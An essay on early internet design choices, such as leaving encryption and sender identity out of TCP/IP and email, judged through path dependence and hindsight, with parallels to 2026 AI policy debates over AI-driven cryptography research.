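# Early internet decisions that could have gone differently, and the comparable decisions open in AI

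## How to judge a past design decision

The internet is a worldwide set of separately owned computer networks that exchange data by following the same published sets of rules, called protocols. Two protocols are basic to it. The Internet Protocol (IP) labels small packets of data with an address and moves them from network to network. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts the packets back in order at the far end and gets lost ones sent again. Email, the web and most other applications run on top of these two protocols, together called TCP/IP. A programmer can therefore write an email program without knowing whether the messages will travel over a telephone line, a satellite link or glass fibre. But each application has to supply, or do without, anything TCP/IP leaves out.

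Between 1973 and 2000, a fairly small number of engineers, companies, legislators and judges decided how the internet would handle encryption, identity, openness, payment and legal liability. Critics blame those choices for online fraud, tracking and the power of a few large platforms. Others say the internet would not have grown without them. The argument matters again because, as of December 2026, companies and governments face comparable decisions about AI: how to identify AI agents (AI systems that act on someone's behalf), which protocols and models to keep open, who pays for assistants, and who is responsible for the harm they cause.

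### Who decided what, 1973 to 2000

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a network funded by ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. It began running in late 1969 with four sites, as Malcic (2016) recounts in *The problem of future users*, a history of how engineers named and numbered the network's computers. The ARPANET's first protocols served only that network, and TCP/IP came out of the effort to connect it to others.

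| Date | Who decided | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1974 | Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn, engineers at Stanford and ARPA | Designed the protocol that became TCP/IP |
| January 1983 | The Defense Department managers of the ARPANET | Moved the whole network to TCP/IP |
| 1982–1983 | Jon Postel, Paul Mockapetris and fellow engineers | Specified the domain name system, which lets people use names in place of numerical addresses |
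| 1993 | CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where Tim Berners-Lee invented the web | Put the web's basic software in the public domain |
| 1994 | Netscape, a browser maker | Added cookies, small files by which a site recognises a returning browser |
| 1995 | The US government | Handed its research backbone, NSFNET, to private companies and lifted the ban on commercial traffic |
| 1996 | Congress | Passed Section 230, which shields online services from most liability for what their users post |
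| 1997 | The Internet Engineering Task Force, a volunteer standards body | Published a cookie standard whose privacy defaults the big browser makers did not adopt |
| 1997 | A federal appeals court | Read Section 230 broadly in *Zeran v. America Online* |
| 2000 | The US Commerce Department | Loosened its export limits on strong encryption |

Until the early 1990s, the people making these decisions were mostly engineers spending public money, and a few dozen people could settle a question by exchanging memos. After that, companies with products to sell, and then Congress and the courts, made most of the lasting choices.

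David Clark of MIT, who has worked on the internet's design since the mid-1970s, argues in *The Contingent Internet* (2016) that some global computer network was close to certain, because the idea was already "in the air" in the 1960s. But rival conceptions existed at the launch, and he thinks different choices could have produced a very different internet. Finn Brunton, who wrote a history of spam, goes further in *Alternative Visions of the Internet*, a 2026 letter to *Issues in Science and Technology*. He calls the present arrangement, with its advertising and surveillance, "a failure of vision and of nerve". Brunton's claim that people should have chosen differently is much harder to establish than Clark's claim that they could have.

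### How an early lead becomes permanent

Economists use the term path dependence for the way early choices limit later ones or make them harder. For example, the economic-history encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting neighbours use it. The gauge of the first lines therefore influences everyone who builds later. The process can end in lock-in, where users stay with an option because others use it, even if another would serve them better.

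The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of how this happens in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published it in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In the model, users arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses once between two technologies, A and B. Half the users are type R and half are type S. An R user values A at 10 and B at 6, and an S user values A at 6 and B at 10. A technology's value to each new user rises by 1 for every earlier adopter.

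Suppose 12 people have chosen A and 7 have chosen B when an S user arrives. B is worth 10 + 7 = 17 to that user and A is worth 6 + 12 = 18, so the user chooses A despite personally preferring B. The count is now 13 to 7, and the next S user compares 19 for A with 17 for B. In general, an S user chooses A when 6 plus the number of A adopters exceeds 10 plus the number of B adopters, which first happens when A leads by 5. R users prefer A anyway, so from then on everyone chooses A and its lead keeps growing. B wins in the same way if it gets 5 ahead.

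Before either technology reaches that point, the lead rises by one when an R user arrives and falls by one when an S user does, and the two are equally likely. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online exposition, treats the lead as a random walk between two barriers that eventually hits one of them and ends there for good. From a level start, each technology has an even chance of winning, and the race takes 25 arrivals on average. If the first three arrivals all happen to be R users, A's chance rises to 80 per cent, although its quality has not changed. (The 25 arrivals and the 80 per cent both assume that a user who faces an exact tie follows personal taste.) If each adopter made a technology less attractive instead, as happens when demand drives up the price of a scarce input, the market would settle near an even split whatever the order of arrival.

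The same arithmetic shows why timing matters. When A first leads by 5, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would bring the next S user back to B. A hundred users later, the subsidy would have to exceed 101. In the internet's history, a decision point is the period before one option gains such a lead, when several options are still practical and the choice rests with few people.

When tastes are this evenly divided, nobody can say that the wrong technology won. In another of Arthur's examples, the wrong one does win. All users are alike, and the first would get a benefit of 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster with use and would overtake A after thirty adoptions. Each early user sensibly picks A, so B never gets the adoptions it needs to improve.

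Arthur got these results by assuming that users cannot wait, that they do not look ahead, and that nobody owns either technology or can set its price. The first two assumptions fit a communications protocol badly, because people choosing one care about who will join later. Arthur thought expectations tend to make lock-in worse, since believing that A will win is a reason to choose A.

### When an outcome deserves blame

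If the internet did lock in an inferior arrangement, whether anyone is at fault depends on what people could have known when they chose it. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) sorts path dependence into three degrees. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects and is costly to leave, but no alternative would have been better. In the second, people regret the choice because an alternative proves better, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, somebody knew or could have found out that a feasible alternative was better, counting all its costs, but people adopted the inferior option anyway.

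Only the third degree, an avoidable error, justifies blame. People who made the best choice they could, given what they could have known, did nothing wrong even if it turned out badly, and telling their successors to "choose better" gives them nothing to act on. Liebowitz and Margolis complain that writers on the subject confuse the degrees by showing that history matters, which is easy, and then assuming that someone made an avoidable error.

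They also doubt that avoidable errors are common in markets. If B is better and somebody knows it, that person can profit by buying the rights to B while they are cheap, paying early users to adopt it, and recovering the outlay once B's advantages appear. Lock-in survives only if somebody can see the better path yet fails to profit from it, while ordinary users see only their own next payoff. They are criticizing Arthur's example with payoffs of 10 and 4, and they do not discuss the race between R and S users.

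Liebowitz and Margolis's main evidence is the contest between two home video formats, which other writers had offered as a case of the worse product winning. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA brought out VHS machines in the summer of 1977. A larger cassette held more tape, so VHS could record for four hours when Betamax managed two. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Nor do the four magazine reviews they cite show that Betamax had the better picture, since VHS won two, Betamax won one, and one found no difference. Betamax lost its early lead to a product that buyers preferred. Liebowitz and Margolis had already disputed the other famous case, Paul David's 1985 account of the QWERTY keyboard, in which typists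 and manufacturers stayed with an inferior layout because each waited for the other to switch.

David, an economic historian, answered that a path-dependent process is one whose past cannot be undone, and that such a process need not waste anything. But he did not assume that it would turn out well. In a 1992 passage that Liebowitz and Margolis quote, he wrote that inherited technologies "cannot legitimately be presumed" to be socially optimal. They disagree largely about who has the burden of proof.

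Arthur argued that if a technology improves with use, it is unfair to compare today's winner with the loser as it was when people abandoned it. He suggested that steam cars might have been better than petrol cars if they had received the same decades of development. Liebowitz and Margolis, using electric cars as their example, respond that nobody can confirm or refute arguments of this type because they depend on knowledge that nobody ever acquired. Both points seem right, and together they are a reason to give more weight to what a rejected option could do at the time than to what it might have become.

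However, the profit argument applies only if someone can own the better technology. Arthur's model had set aside technologies that someone could patent and price, and TCP/IP and the web fit the model because they were open to all. No investor could have subsidised a better open protocol and then collected rent from everyone who used it. Defense Department managers could still order a whole network to switch, as they did in 1983, and Congress could legislate a change. The objection is still right that a critic should name a specific alternative and count what it would have cost, including the cost of getting everyone to adopt it.

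### What the deciders could know

David Collingridge's 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*, contains the best-known statement of the timing problem. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge's dilemma is that these two conditions seldom hold together. Early on, a technology is easy to change but poorly understood. By the time its effects are clear, change has become slow and expensive. The book's example, which Croy (1996) discusses in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, is the car. In 1908 its makers could have changed almost anything about it, but nobody could foresee the smog. Late change is hard partly for political reasons. The *UCLA Law Review* article *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and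 obstruct control.

The internet's early planning shows the first half of the dilemma. In 1982 Clark counted no more than 25 active networks and a few hundred computers. The guidelines then allowed for 1,000 networks of 25 computers each, or 25,000 computers at most. Clark was arguing for more room, but still expected far too little growth. In a much later interview, which the History News Network carried as *One of the Internet's pioneers says he was inspired by his research*, Clark said the group "consistently underestimated what was going to happen".

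Collingridge concluded that people who must decide in ignorance should prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that a person who truly cannot predict anything cannot tell how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring air pollution. Croy's better suggestion is that ignorance comes in degrees. Most technologies are partly understood for most of their lives, and a sensible developer keeps at least some correctable options among those under way. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find a related idea in Collingridge's own work, that experience with similar decisions can warn people off a big mistake before they know much about the new technology. The designers of a computer network could not predict its size, but they could learn from telephones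 and the post, so it is fair to ask whether they could have foreseen a kind of harm, though not whether they foresaw its scale.

Anyone who judges an early internet decision today already knows how it turned out, and this distorts judgement. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The possible endings were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Fischhoff told one group nothing about the ending, told each of four other groups that a different ending had happened, and then asked everyone how likely each ending had been, given the account. Students who were told nothing put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent, while those who believed it had happened put it at about 57. For a Gurkha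 victory the figures were about 21 and 38. In a second experiment, people who knew the outcome were asked to answer as if they did not, and they still overestimated what they would have known. A third found the same error when people guessed what others had known, as a critic of the early internet has to do.

Later work suggests the effect is smaller and less reliable than its fame implies. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of repeated studies, lists three replications. Chen and colleagues found the bias in 2021 when they repeated the second experiment with 890 people, but two other attempts failed, one of them by Seda and colleagues in 2025. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17, which varied with how familiar people were with the task. So hindsight does not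 disqualify every retrospective judgement, and in any case it is easy to guard against the bias by relying on what people wrote down before they knew the outcome.

### Four tests

A claim about what would have happened if a decision had gone differently is a counterfactual. Historians who take counterfactuals seriously have developed rules to keep them from turning into fiction, and two matter most here. The first is to change as little as possible. If a critic changes one clause of a bill or one default in a browser, the rest of the evidence about the period still applies, but imagining a 1983 in which telephone companies had designed everything leaves almost no evidence to reason from. The second, which the historian Niall Ferguson pressed in the 1990s, is to consider only options that people at the time demonstrably considered. This guards against hindsight, because someone who did not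 know the outcome must have written the alternative down.

Such records are unusually good for the early internet. Its engineers argued in numbered public memos called Requests for Comments, many of which Malcic quotes. When Peggy Karp proposed standard names for the ARPANET's computers in 1971, Robert Braden of UCLA begged colleagues not to inflict "systems programmers' midnight decisions on all future Network users". In 1973 L. P. Deutsch complained that nobody had held a general discussion of addressing across several networks. The engineers later put a new naming system on top of the old numbers, when the whole internet had only a few hundred computers. The memos record options, warnings and what was known on a given date, but they contain much less about what companies or legislators were thinking.

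Four tests follow from all this.

1. **Was an alternative on the table?** Somebody at the time must have proposed it, or tried it, in a form specific enough to assess.
2. **Was the harm foreseeable?** People with the relevant experience must have been able to see what kind of harm was coming. Without this the case is one for regret only.
3. **Could the deciders afford the alternative?** The price includes money, computing power, delay and the legal authority to act, as well as whatever good the alternative would have prevented.
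4. **Would it have lasted and done better?** Arthur's model gives this test its force. A safer protocol that loses the adoption race to a simpler one protects nobody.

The first three questions are about the people who made the decision. The fourth, about what would have happened if they had chosen differently, is the hardest to answer, and critics tend to skip it.

Spam, which Congress took up just after this period, shows how the tests can give different results. In 2003, as Rebecca Coyne recounts in the 2026 essay *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, Congress let advertisers email anyone who had not opted out. It could instead have required advertisers to get consent first, as California and Delaware had already done. The harm was already visible. Two lawyers had posted an advertisement to more than 5,500 discussion boards in 1994, and spam had grown ever since. Congress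 had the authority to act and a precedent, having banned unsolicited advertising by fax in 1991, although marketers warned that heavy regulation could "strangle electronic commerce at birth".

The case is weaker on the fourth test. One filtering company found that 97 per cent of spam in 2004 broke the lenient law Congress had passed, and AOL saw more spam arriving from abroad. Senders who ignored a weak rule would probably have ignored a strict one too, at least where no court could reach them. A consent rule that let recipients sue might have restrained American companies that wanted to stay within the law. Coyne, who thinks Congress chose badly, does not think the states or the campaigners would have stopped spam for good.

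## Encryption left out of the internet's basic protocols, 1973 to 1983

Every internet packet begins with a header, which holds the numerical addresses of the sender and destination and some bookkeeping data. Gateways, now usually called routers, read the destination address and pass the packet on towards it.

This procedure does not establish who sent a packet. The sending machine fills in its own address, and a gateway needs only the destination to forward the packet, so in the original design a packet with a false return address was still delivered. Anyone who controls a machine or a line along the route can also read the contents, unless the application has encrypted them. TCP and IP attach checksums, numbers that the sender calculates from the packet and the receiver calculates again on arrival. A checksum detects accidental damage, such as that caused by noise on a line, but the formula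 is public and uses no secret, so a person who deliberately alters a packet can also replace the checksum with a correct one.

Cryptography lets two computers hide their messages from everyone in between, detect any alteration, and prove to each other which keys they hold. The engineers who designed TCP/IP knew this but left cryptography out of the protocols.

### What the designers wanted most

Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, listed seven goals behind the design (DARPA is a later name for ARPA):

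1. Communication continues when networks or gateways fail.
2. The internet supports several types of communication service.
3. It works over many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts of it.
5. It is cost effective.
6. Connecting a new computer takes little effort.
7. Its operators can account for the resources people use.

Clark ranked the goals by importance and wrote that a different order would have produced "an entirely different network architecture". Survival came first and accountability last because the Defense Department expected to use the network in war, when commanders care more about getting messages through than about who used how much capacity. Clark used accountability to mean the kind of record-keeping that lets a telephone company send bills, although a network that billed people would also have needed some way to identify them. He thought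 a commercial design would have put accountability first and survival last.

The first goal also led the designers to keep the record of each conversation in the two computers at its ends. If a gateway held the record and then failed, the conversation would be lost. A gateway therefore has nothing to check an arriving packet against. The same choice later let two computers encrypt their traffic without changes to the gateways between them.

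The seven goals in Clark's 1988 paper do not include security. In a 2013 commentary, he called the omission "somewhat odd" and observed that the paper gives no hint that an attacker might cause the failures it discusses. Security came first in a list of requirements he had drawn up around 2008 for a future internet. He also admitted that he found it hard to reconstruct the group's thinking. The 1988 paper is good evidence of what the designers cared about most, but much weaker evidence of what they considered and rejected.

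### What they could have used

In conventional encryption, the two ends share a secret key. If every pair of computers on a network needs its own key, *n* computers need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys. That is 44,850 keys for 300 computers, and more than 312 million for the 25,000 computers that the planners allowed for in 1982. Somebody also has to deliver each key so that no eavesdropper can intercept it.

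Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way round this problem in 1976, with contributions from Ralph Merkle of the University of California. In public-key cryptography, each party has a pair of keys and publishes one. Two strangers can then agree on a secret even if an eavesdropper hears everything they exchange, and 300 computers need only 300 pairs of keys. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT followed with RSA, which could both encrypt and sign messages. Someone still has to vouch that a published key belongs to the computer it is listed under.

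The two lines of work ran side by side:

| Date | The protocols | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1974 | Cerf and Kahn design TCP and publish it | The US standards bureau asks for a civilian encryption method, and only IBM responds |
| 1975 | Teams at Stanford, the contractor BBN and University College London build the first versions | Cerf starts work with the National Security Agency (NSA) on encrypting packets |
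| 1976 | Redesign continues | Diffie and Hellman publish public-key cryptography |
| 1977 | Redesign continues | RSA appears, and IBM's method becomes the federal Data Encryption Standard (DES) |
| 1978 | Engineers are standardising the protocols | |
| 1 January 1983 | The ARPANET switches to TCP/IP | |

In *Internet Answers to Questions*, Cerf counts four rounds of design before the protocol reached its lasting form. Nobody outside the secret agencies could have included public-key encryption in the first round. By the fourth, the idea was public and a practical method existed, and the switchover to the new protocol was still several years away. A critic has to argue that the designers should have used those years differently.

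### The NSA's part

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. In the decades after the Second World War, it did most of the country's research on cryptography. In 1972 Larry Roberts, who ran the ARPANET's funding, proposed joint work on network security to the agency. In Freshfields' *Turing with Vint and Whit*, a 2023 conversation with Cerf, Diffie says the proposal failed over secrecy. The NSA's deputy director for research wanted to do only classified research, which Roberts's office did not want to fund. Roberts then raised the subject with the scientists he funded, including Diffie's boss at Stanford, and Diffie was soon spending nearly all his time on it.

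From about 1975, Cerf worked with the NSA on what he described in April 2014 as a classified project to build a secure internet. "At the time I couldn't share that with my friends," he said, as quoted in Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start*, whose full headline blames the NSA. Leyden (2014) went further in *Vint Cerf wanted to make internet secure from the start*, writing that the agency had been a barrier to standard encryption from the internet's beginnings. Cerf's own words support the narrower claim that secrecy stopped him from sharing what he knew.

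Cerf's knowledge was also less useful than the headlines suggest. In the 2023 conversation, he explained that the project began with equipment made for continuous transmissions on a single line. Packets can arrive out of order, so each had to carry a marker showing where in the stream of key material it belonged. The team later built a packet encryptor around DES, which was public by 1977. Its users still needed their keys physically delivered, which Cerf called "a nightmare". His colleagues didn't have this working prototype, but it still had the key delivery problem that public keys would solve.

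A stronger complaint about secrecy concerns Britain. According to Diffie, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had the idea of public-key cryptography by 1970. Ellis's colleagues later worked out close equivalents of both the Stanford and the MIT methods, but GCHQ published none of this work. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* describes an internal NSA memo from October 1976, with the subject line "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret", which shows that the agency knew of the British work by then. If GCHQ had published the idea in 1970, Cerf and Kahn could have known of it before they began work on the internet's protocols.

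### Cerf's explanations

Cerf has explained the omission several times, with varying degrees of regret. At a Heidelberg press conference covered by Computerworld, he said he would have liked to include public-key cryptography but doubted he "could have gotten away with" it. The technique was new when the protocols were being standardised, and he did not want to rework everything. He said that if he could go back, he "probably would try" to include it.

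He was less sure in the interview for the South China Morning Post's *The internet was born with two major flaws*. He said he had already spent five years on the project and wanted to see it run. He still had to get the software onto several operating systems and set a deadline for the older networks to switch. He also said that most early users were students, and many might have lost their keys and locked themselves out, so a secure network might never have caught on. In 2023 he told Diffie that he had waited because it was clear that engineers could add encryption later.

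These accounts come from a man explaining his own decision from memory, decades later. In each, he says that the method arrived when the design was well advanced and that he chose not to reopen it, but the accounts differ on whether he should have.

Evidence from the period supports his fear about keys. *Under the Radar* (Landau, 2014), a history of the NSA's work on private communications, describes the secure telephones the agency developed for officials and defence contractors in the 1970s. The first model cost $35,000. The second cost half as much, but a central system managed the keys for every call, so calls were extremely slow to make. An NSA historian wrote that even people who had one used it only when they had plenty of time or were certain to discuss classified material. If officials with secrets to protect avoided encryption because of the wait, students sharing research files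 would probably have avoided it too.

### The warnings

The danger was already known. In 1967 Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, told a computing conference how outsiders might get at data in remotely used computers, including by tapping the lines. He then chaired a Defense Department task force that reported on the problem in detail in 1970, although the department kept the report classified until 1975. The government also knew that Soviet agents were listening to American telephone calls. By the 1970s, as Landau recounts, AT&T sent 70 per cent of its traffic by microwave radio, which anyone with a receiver near the path could pick up.

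In December 1973, Bob Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet local network, warned the ARPANET's engineers about lax security in a memo, RFC 602, titled *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*. He complained that people chose passwords such as their initials, and that some of the network's dial-in points served any caller without asking for a name. Somebody had recently crashed at least two large machines in suspicious circumstances, and two high-school students had obtained the master password of a third. Metcalfe was worried about careless computer owners. His examples had little to do with eavesdropping, so a stronger packet format would not have helped much.

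### The Morris worm and the California report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor, draws a lesson for AI from this history. It argues that the internet's first protocols suited a small, trusted community and that their weaknesses were then locked in. It concludes that governments should build safety into AI early, because the chance to do so will pass.

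Bommasani and colleagues' main example is the worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released in 1988. He wanted to count the machines on the internet, but his program copied itself far faster than he intended and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. A court convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Bommasani and colleagues complain that such prosecutions took the place of structural reform.

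The worm is a poor example of what the protocols lacked. It exploited a programming error in a service that reported who was logged in, and a debugging feature that many sites had left switched on in a common mail program. It also guessed weak passwords, the fault Metcalfe had described fifteen years earlier, and moved between machines that trusted one another's users. The worm would have spread just as well in encrypted packets. Checking the sender would not have helped much either, because each infected machine was a legitimate member of the network and would have held valid keys.

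Another piece of the report's evidence has the same problem. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1976 article that counted 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. The passage they quote attributes the crimes to the complexity and disorganisation of operating systems. The report's estimate of the damage is also hard to use. They put the cost to the United States at "millions of dollars annually", and in the next sentence put consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which for the United States would be hundreds of billions of dollars or more. They do not separate the losses due to the protocols from those due to faulty software, stolen passwords and fraud.

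A version of their argument still holds, because the Defense Department paid for much of the early network and could have demanded safer operating systems and better passwords from the sites it funded. But that decision was separate from the one about TCP/IP and did not have to be made before 1983.

### Two omissions, one easier to repair

The designers also came to regret giving each internet address only 32 binary digits, which allows 2³², or about 4.3 billion, addresses. That was more than one for every person alive at the time. Some engineers argued for addresses of variable length, but the others rejected the idea because it needed extra processing and, as Cerf told Computerworld, computers were very expensive. He thinks asking for 128 digits, which the newer version of the protocol provides, would have been "laughable" for an experiment.

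The short address was a mistake about scale, of the sort Collingridge's dilemma predicts, and it is hard to blame anyone for it. It has been harder to correct than the lack of encryption, because every gateway has to read the address, and a longer one needs new software or equipment all along the route. Engineers began work on the replacement, IPv6, in the mid-1990s and launched it officially in 2012. Several years later, Google found that only a little over a quarter of its users had an IPv6 address, according to the South China Morning Post.

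Two computers can add encryption without the gateways' help. Netscape did this for the web in 1995 with SSL, which engineers later developed into TLS. When a browser opens a secure page, the site sends a certificate, signed by a company the browser is set to trust, that confirms the site's public key. The browser checks the certificate, the two sides agree on a new secret key, and they encrypt everything that follows in a way that reveals tampering. HTTPS is HTTP, the web's ordinary protocol, with this protection added. By Google's count, Chrome users loaded 30 to 45 per cent of pages over HTTPS in 2015 and at least 95 per cent by 2020.

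IPsec, also first standardised in 1995, encrypts individual packets and so comes closest to the encryption that TCP/IP left out. Companies use it mostly to link their own offices and staff. It never became the normal way for strangers to communicate, because both ends have to be set up for it and browsers already had SSL.

The retrofits largely solved the problem of third parties reading and altering web traffic, but they left other problems unsolved. A certificate shows that a browser has reached a particular domain name, but a fraudster can get one for his own domain. It doesn't identify the visitor, prevent forged email senders, or protect against bugs in the software at either end.

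Adding encryption later was also slow, and the US government's responsibility for that delay is much clearer than its responsibility for what happened in the 1970s. Landau gives two reasons for the delay: few people needed encryption until they began to shop and bank online, and the government opposed it. In May 1989 officials at NIST, the federal standards institute, told the NSA that they wanted a public standard for digital signatures quickly. The government had no objection to signatures themselves, but the NSA opposed making RSA a standard because it could encrypt as well as sign. After twenty-one months of meetings there was still no standard.

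Export controls did more damage, because American companies did not want to sell a strong product at home and a weak one abroad, and many left strong encryption out altogether. Under a 1992 agreement, the government gave quick export approval to software with 40-bit keys, which a personal computer could break in about a month by trying every key. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same machine would have needed more than 5,000 years for a 56-bit DES key.

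Officials had serious reasons for this. The NSA feared losing foreign intelligence, and the FBI feared losing wiretaps in cases such as kidnapping. In 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise called Clipper, a chip for encrypted telephones. Two government agencies would hold the keys and release them under a court order. Almost all of the 320 public comments opposed it. The FBI bought 9,000 of the telephones to start the market, and other buyers bought fewer than 8,000. In 1996 the National Research Council concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Later evidence supports that conclusion, at least for wiretaps. According to Landau, encryption defeated only one of the state wiretaps reported between 2000 and 2011, though few people were encrypting their calls in those years.

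### How the decision fares on the four tests

From 1977, engineers could in principle have encrypted internet traffic by combining public keys with a packet encryptor that Cerf's team had built. The harm of leaving encryption out was also foreseeable, since Ware had described tapped lines before the ARPANET existed.

The difficulty of adding encryption weakens the case against the designers. They would have had to delay a project that had already taken years, run heavy calculations on computers whose time was too expensive to spend even on longer addresses, and find somebody to issue and replace keys. The Defense Department had the authority to order all this. But in 1983 encryption would have protected a research network of only a few hundred computers, and the department could send its secret traffic over separate equipment.

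Built-in encryption also probably would not have lasted. DES was the obvious choice, and the NSA and IBM had settled on a 56-bit key instead of the 64-bit key in an earlier IBM design, which made trying every key 256 times faster. In 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a DES key by brute force. If the encryption method had been as fixed a part of every packet as the address, replacing it might have taken as long as the move to IPv6. The designers could have left room for new methods, but that would have required most of the negotiation between computers that SSL later supplied.

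Diffie thinks the omission was "incredibly lucky". He told Cerf that a network able to keep people out would have kept out start-ups, and that openness made the internet an economic and cultural force. His argument depends on who would have issued the keys. Every secure website now needs a certificate, but start-ups can get one in minutes, often for free. In 1983 the Defense Department would have issued the keys, which makes his argument more plausible for that period.

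The 1983 decision looks reasonable, but it had a drawback that grew because encryption came so late. Google began encrypting Gmail by default only in 2010. Yahoo and Microsoft waited until 2013, when the public learned that the NSA had been intercepting traffic between companies' data centres. The government's policy from 1989 to 2000 seems more likely to have been an avoidable error. By then encryption methods existed, companies wanted to sell them, and the web was still small enough to adopt them from the start.

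### The same conflict in December 2026

The NSA is again trying to control what outsiders learn about cryptography, this time about how to break it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google have told the government that their AI models are making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, and some officials feared that China would steal the results. All three did, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for such research and a first look at important findings.

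In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the flaws pose no immediate threat and do not affect the newer standards that NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. The companies are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. They did not mention a pause, and they defended their testing by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

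They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who had answered the calls for restraint a day earlier. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that researchers should coordinate with the government before disclosing an attack on systems in use. She objects to slowing the research itself, because cryptographers trust a method only after many people have tried and failed to break it, and because no country can keep a mathematical discovery to itself. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her view has been common among academic cryptographers since the 1970s. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sided with the government on who should decide, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue".

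The case for secrecy is stronger now than it was in 1976, because Diffie and Hellman published a way to protect messages, while publishing an attack could expose people who have not yet changed their systems. That risk justifies withholding the details for a while, but it is a weaker argument for stopping the research. Without the research, defenders would not learn which other methods to replace, and rivals may find the same flaws anyway. GCHQ's secret lasted about six years before Diffie and Hellman reached the idea independently. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese AI models are 90 days behind American ones.

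## Why the internet has no common way to prove who someone is

Encryption alone does not show whose key a computer holds. The internet can partly identify machines and websites. A machine has a numerical address, though a whole household may share one and a phone gets a new one when it changes networks. A website has a domain name, which its certificate confirms. But Cameron and Jones write in *Design Rationale behind the Identity Metasystem Architecture* that in many cases an ordinary certificate meant only that someone had once answered an email sent to the site.

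The internet has no common way to prove who a person is, and each bank, shop and forum checks its visitors in its own way, usually with a password and an email address. An identity layer would be a shared system that any site or service could use to prove who or what is at the other end of a connection. In *The Laws of Identity* (2005), Kim Cameron, then Microsoft's identity architect, argued that without one, hundreds of millions of people had learned to type their names and passwords into almost any form that appeared on their screens. Criminals exploit that habit with fake login pages, a fraud called phishing.

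### How email came to accept any sender

Email is the clearest example of what happens when a protocol accepts a claimed identity without checking it. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Postel, 1982) set out the procedure that mail servers still broadly follow. The sending machine first gives the sender's address, and the receiving machine replies "OK". The sending machine then names each recipient and transmits the text, ending with a line containing only a full stop.

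In Postel's example, Smith, on a computer called Alpha, writes to Jones, Green and Brown, on one called Beta. Beta accepts the message for Jones and Brown but refuses it for Green because it has no user by that name. It does not check Smith at all. The protocol used the sender's address mainly to return error reports, so a sender who gave a false one missed only those reports.

A forger can also fake the "From" line in the text of the message. Mail programs generally display this line, but the 1982 design did not require it to match the address given at the start, so a message from one address could appear to come from another.

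The engineers did expect the address to be genuine. The companion document, the RFC Editor's *Standard for the Format of ARPA Internet Text Messages* (1982), describes the "Sender" line as holding the "authenticated identity" of whoever sent the mail. It also recommends that mail written by a program name the human responsible, since programs "cannot be held accountable for their behavior". But it gave the recipient's machine no way to check the sender's identity. This made sense when people logged in to large shared computers, whose operators knew them and whose software could fill in the address. Owners of personal computers controlled the software themselves, so they could enter any address. Many mail servers would also pass on messages for anyone who connected.

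Postel had thought about unwanted messages seven years earlier, in *On the Junk Mail Problem* (RFC 706; Postel, 1975). He pointed out that a computer on the ARPANET could not refuse messages from a particular source. It had to read everything that arrived, so a malfunctioning machine could swamp it. He proposed letting a computer tell the network's switches to discard messages from any source that was misbehaving or "simply annoying".

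This memo, which people sometimes cite as proof that engineers foresaw spam, shows that they foresaw the nuisance. But Postel was mostly worried about faulty machines, and he did not mention forged senders. His remedy, blocking the source, would fail against them because it works only if the source is known. The kind of harm was still foreseeable in 1982, since anyone who had used the post knew that a letter could carry a false return address. But on a network of a few hundred computers, a victim could usually telephone the operator of the offending machine.

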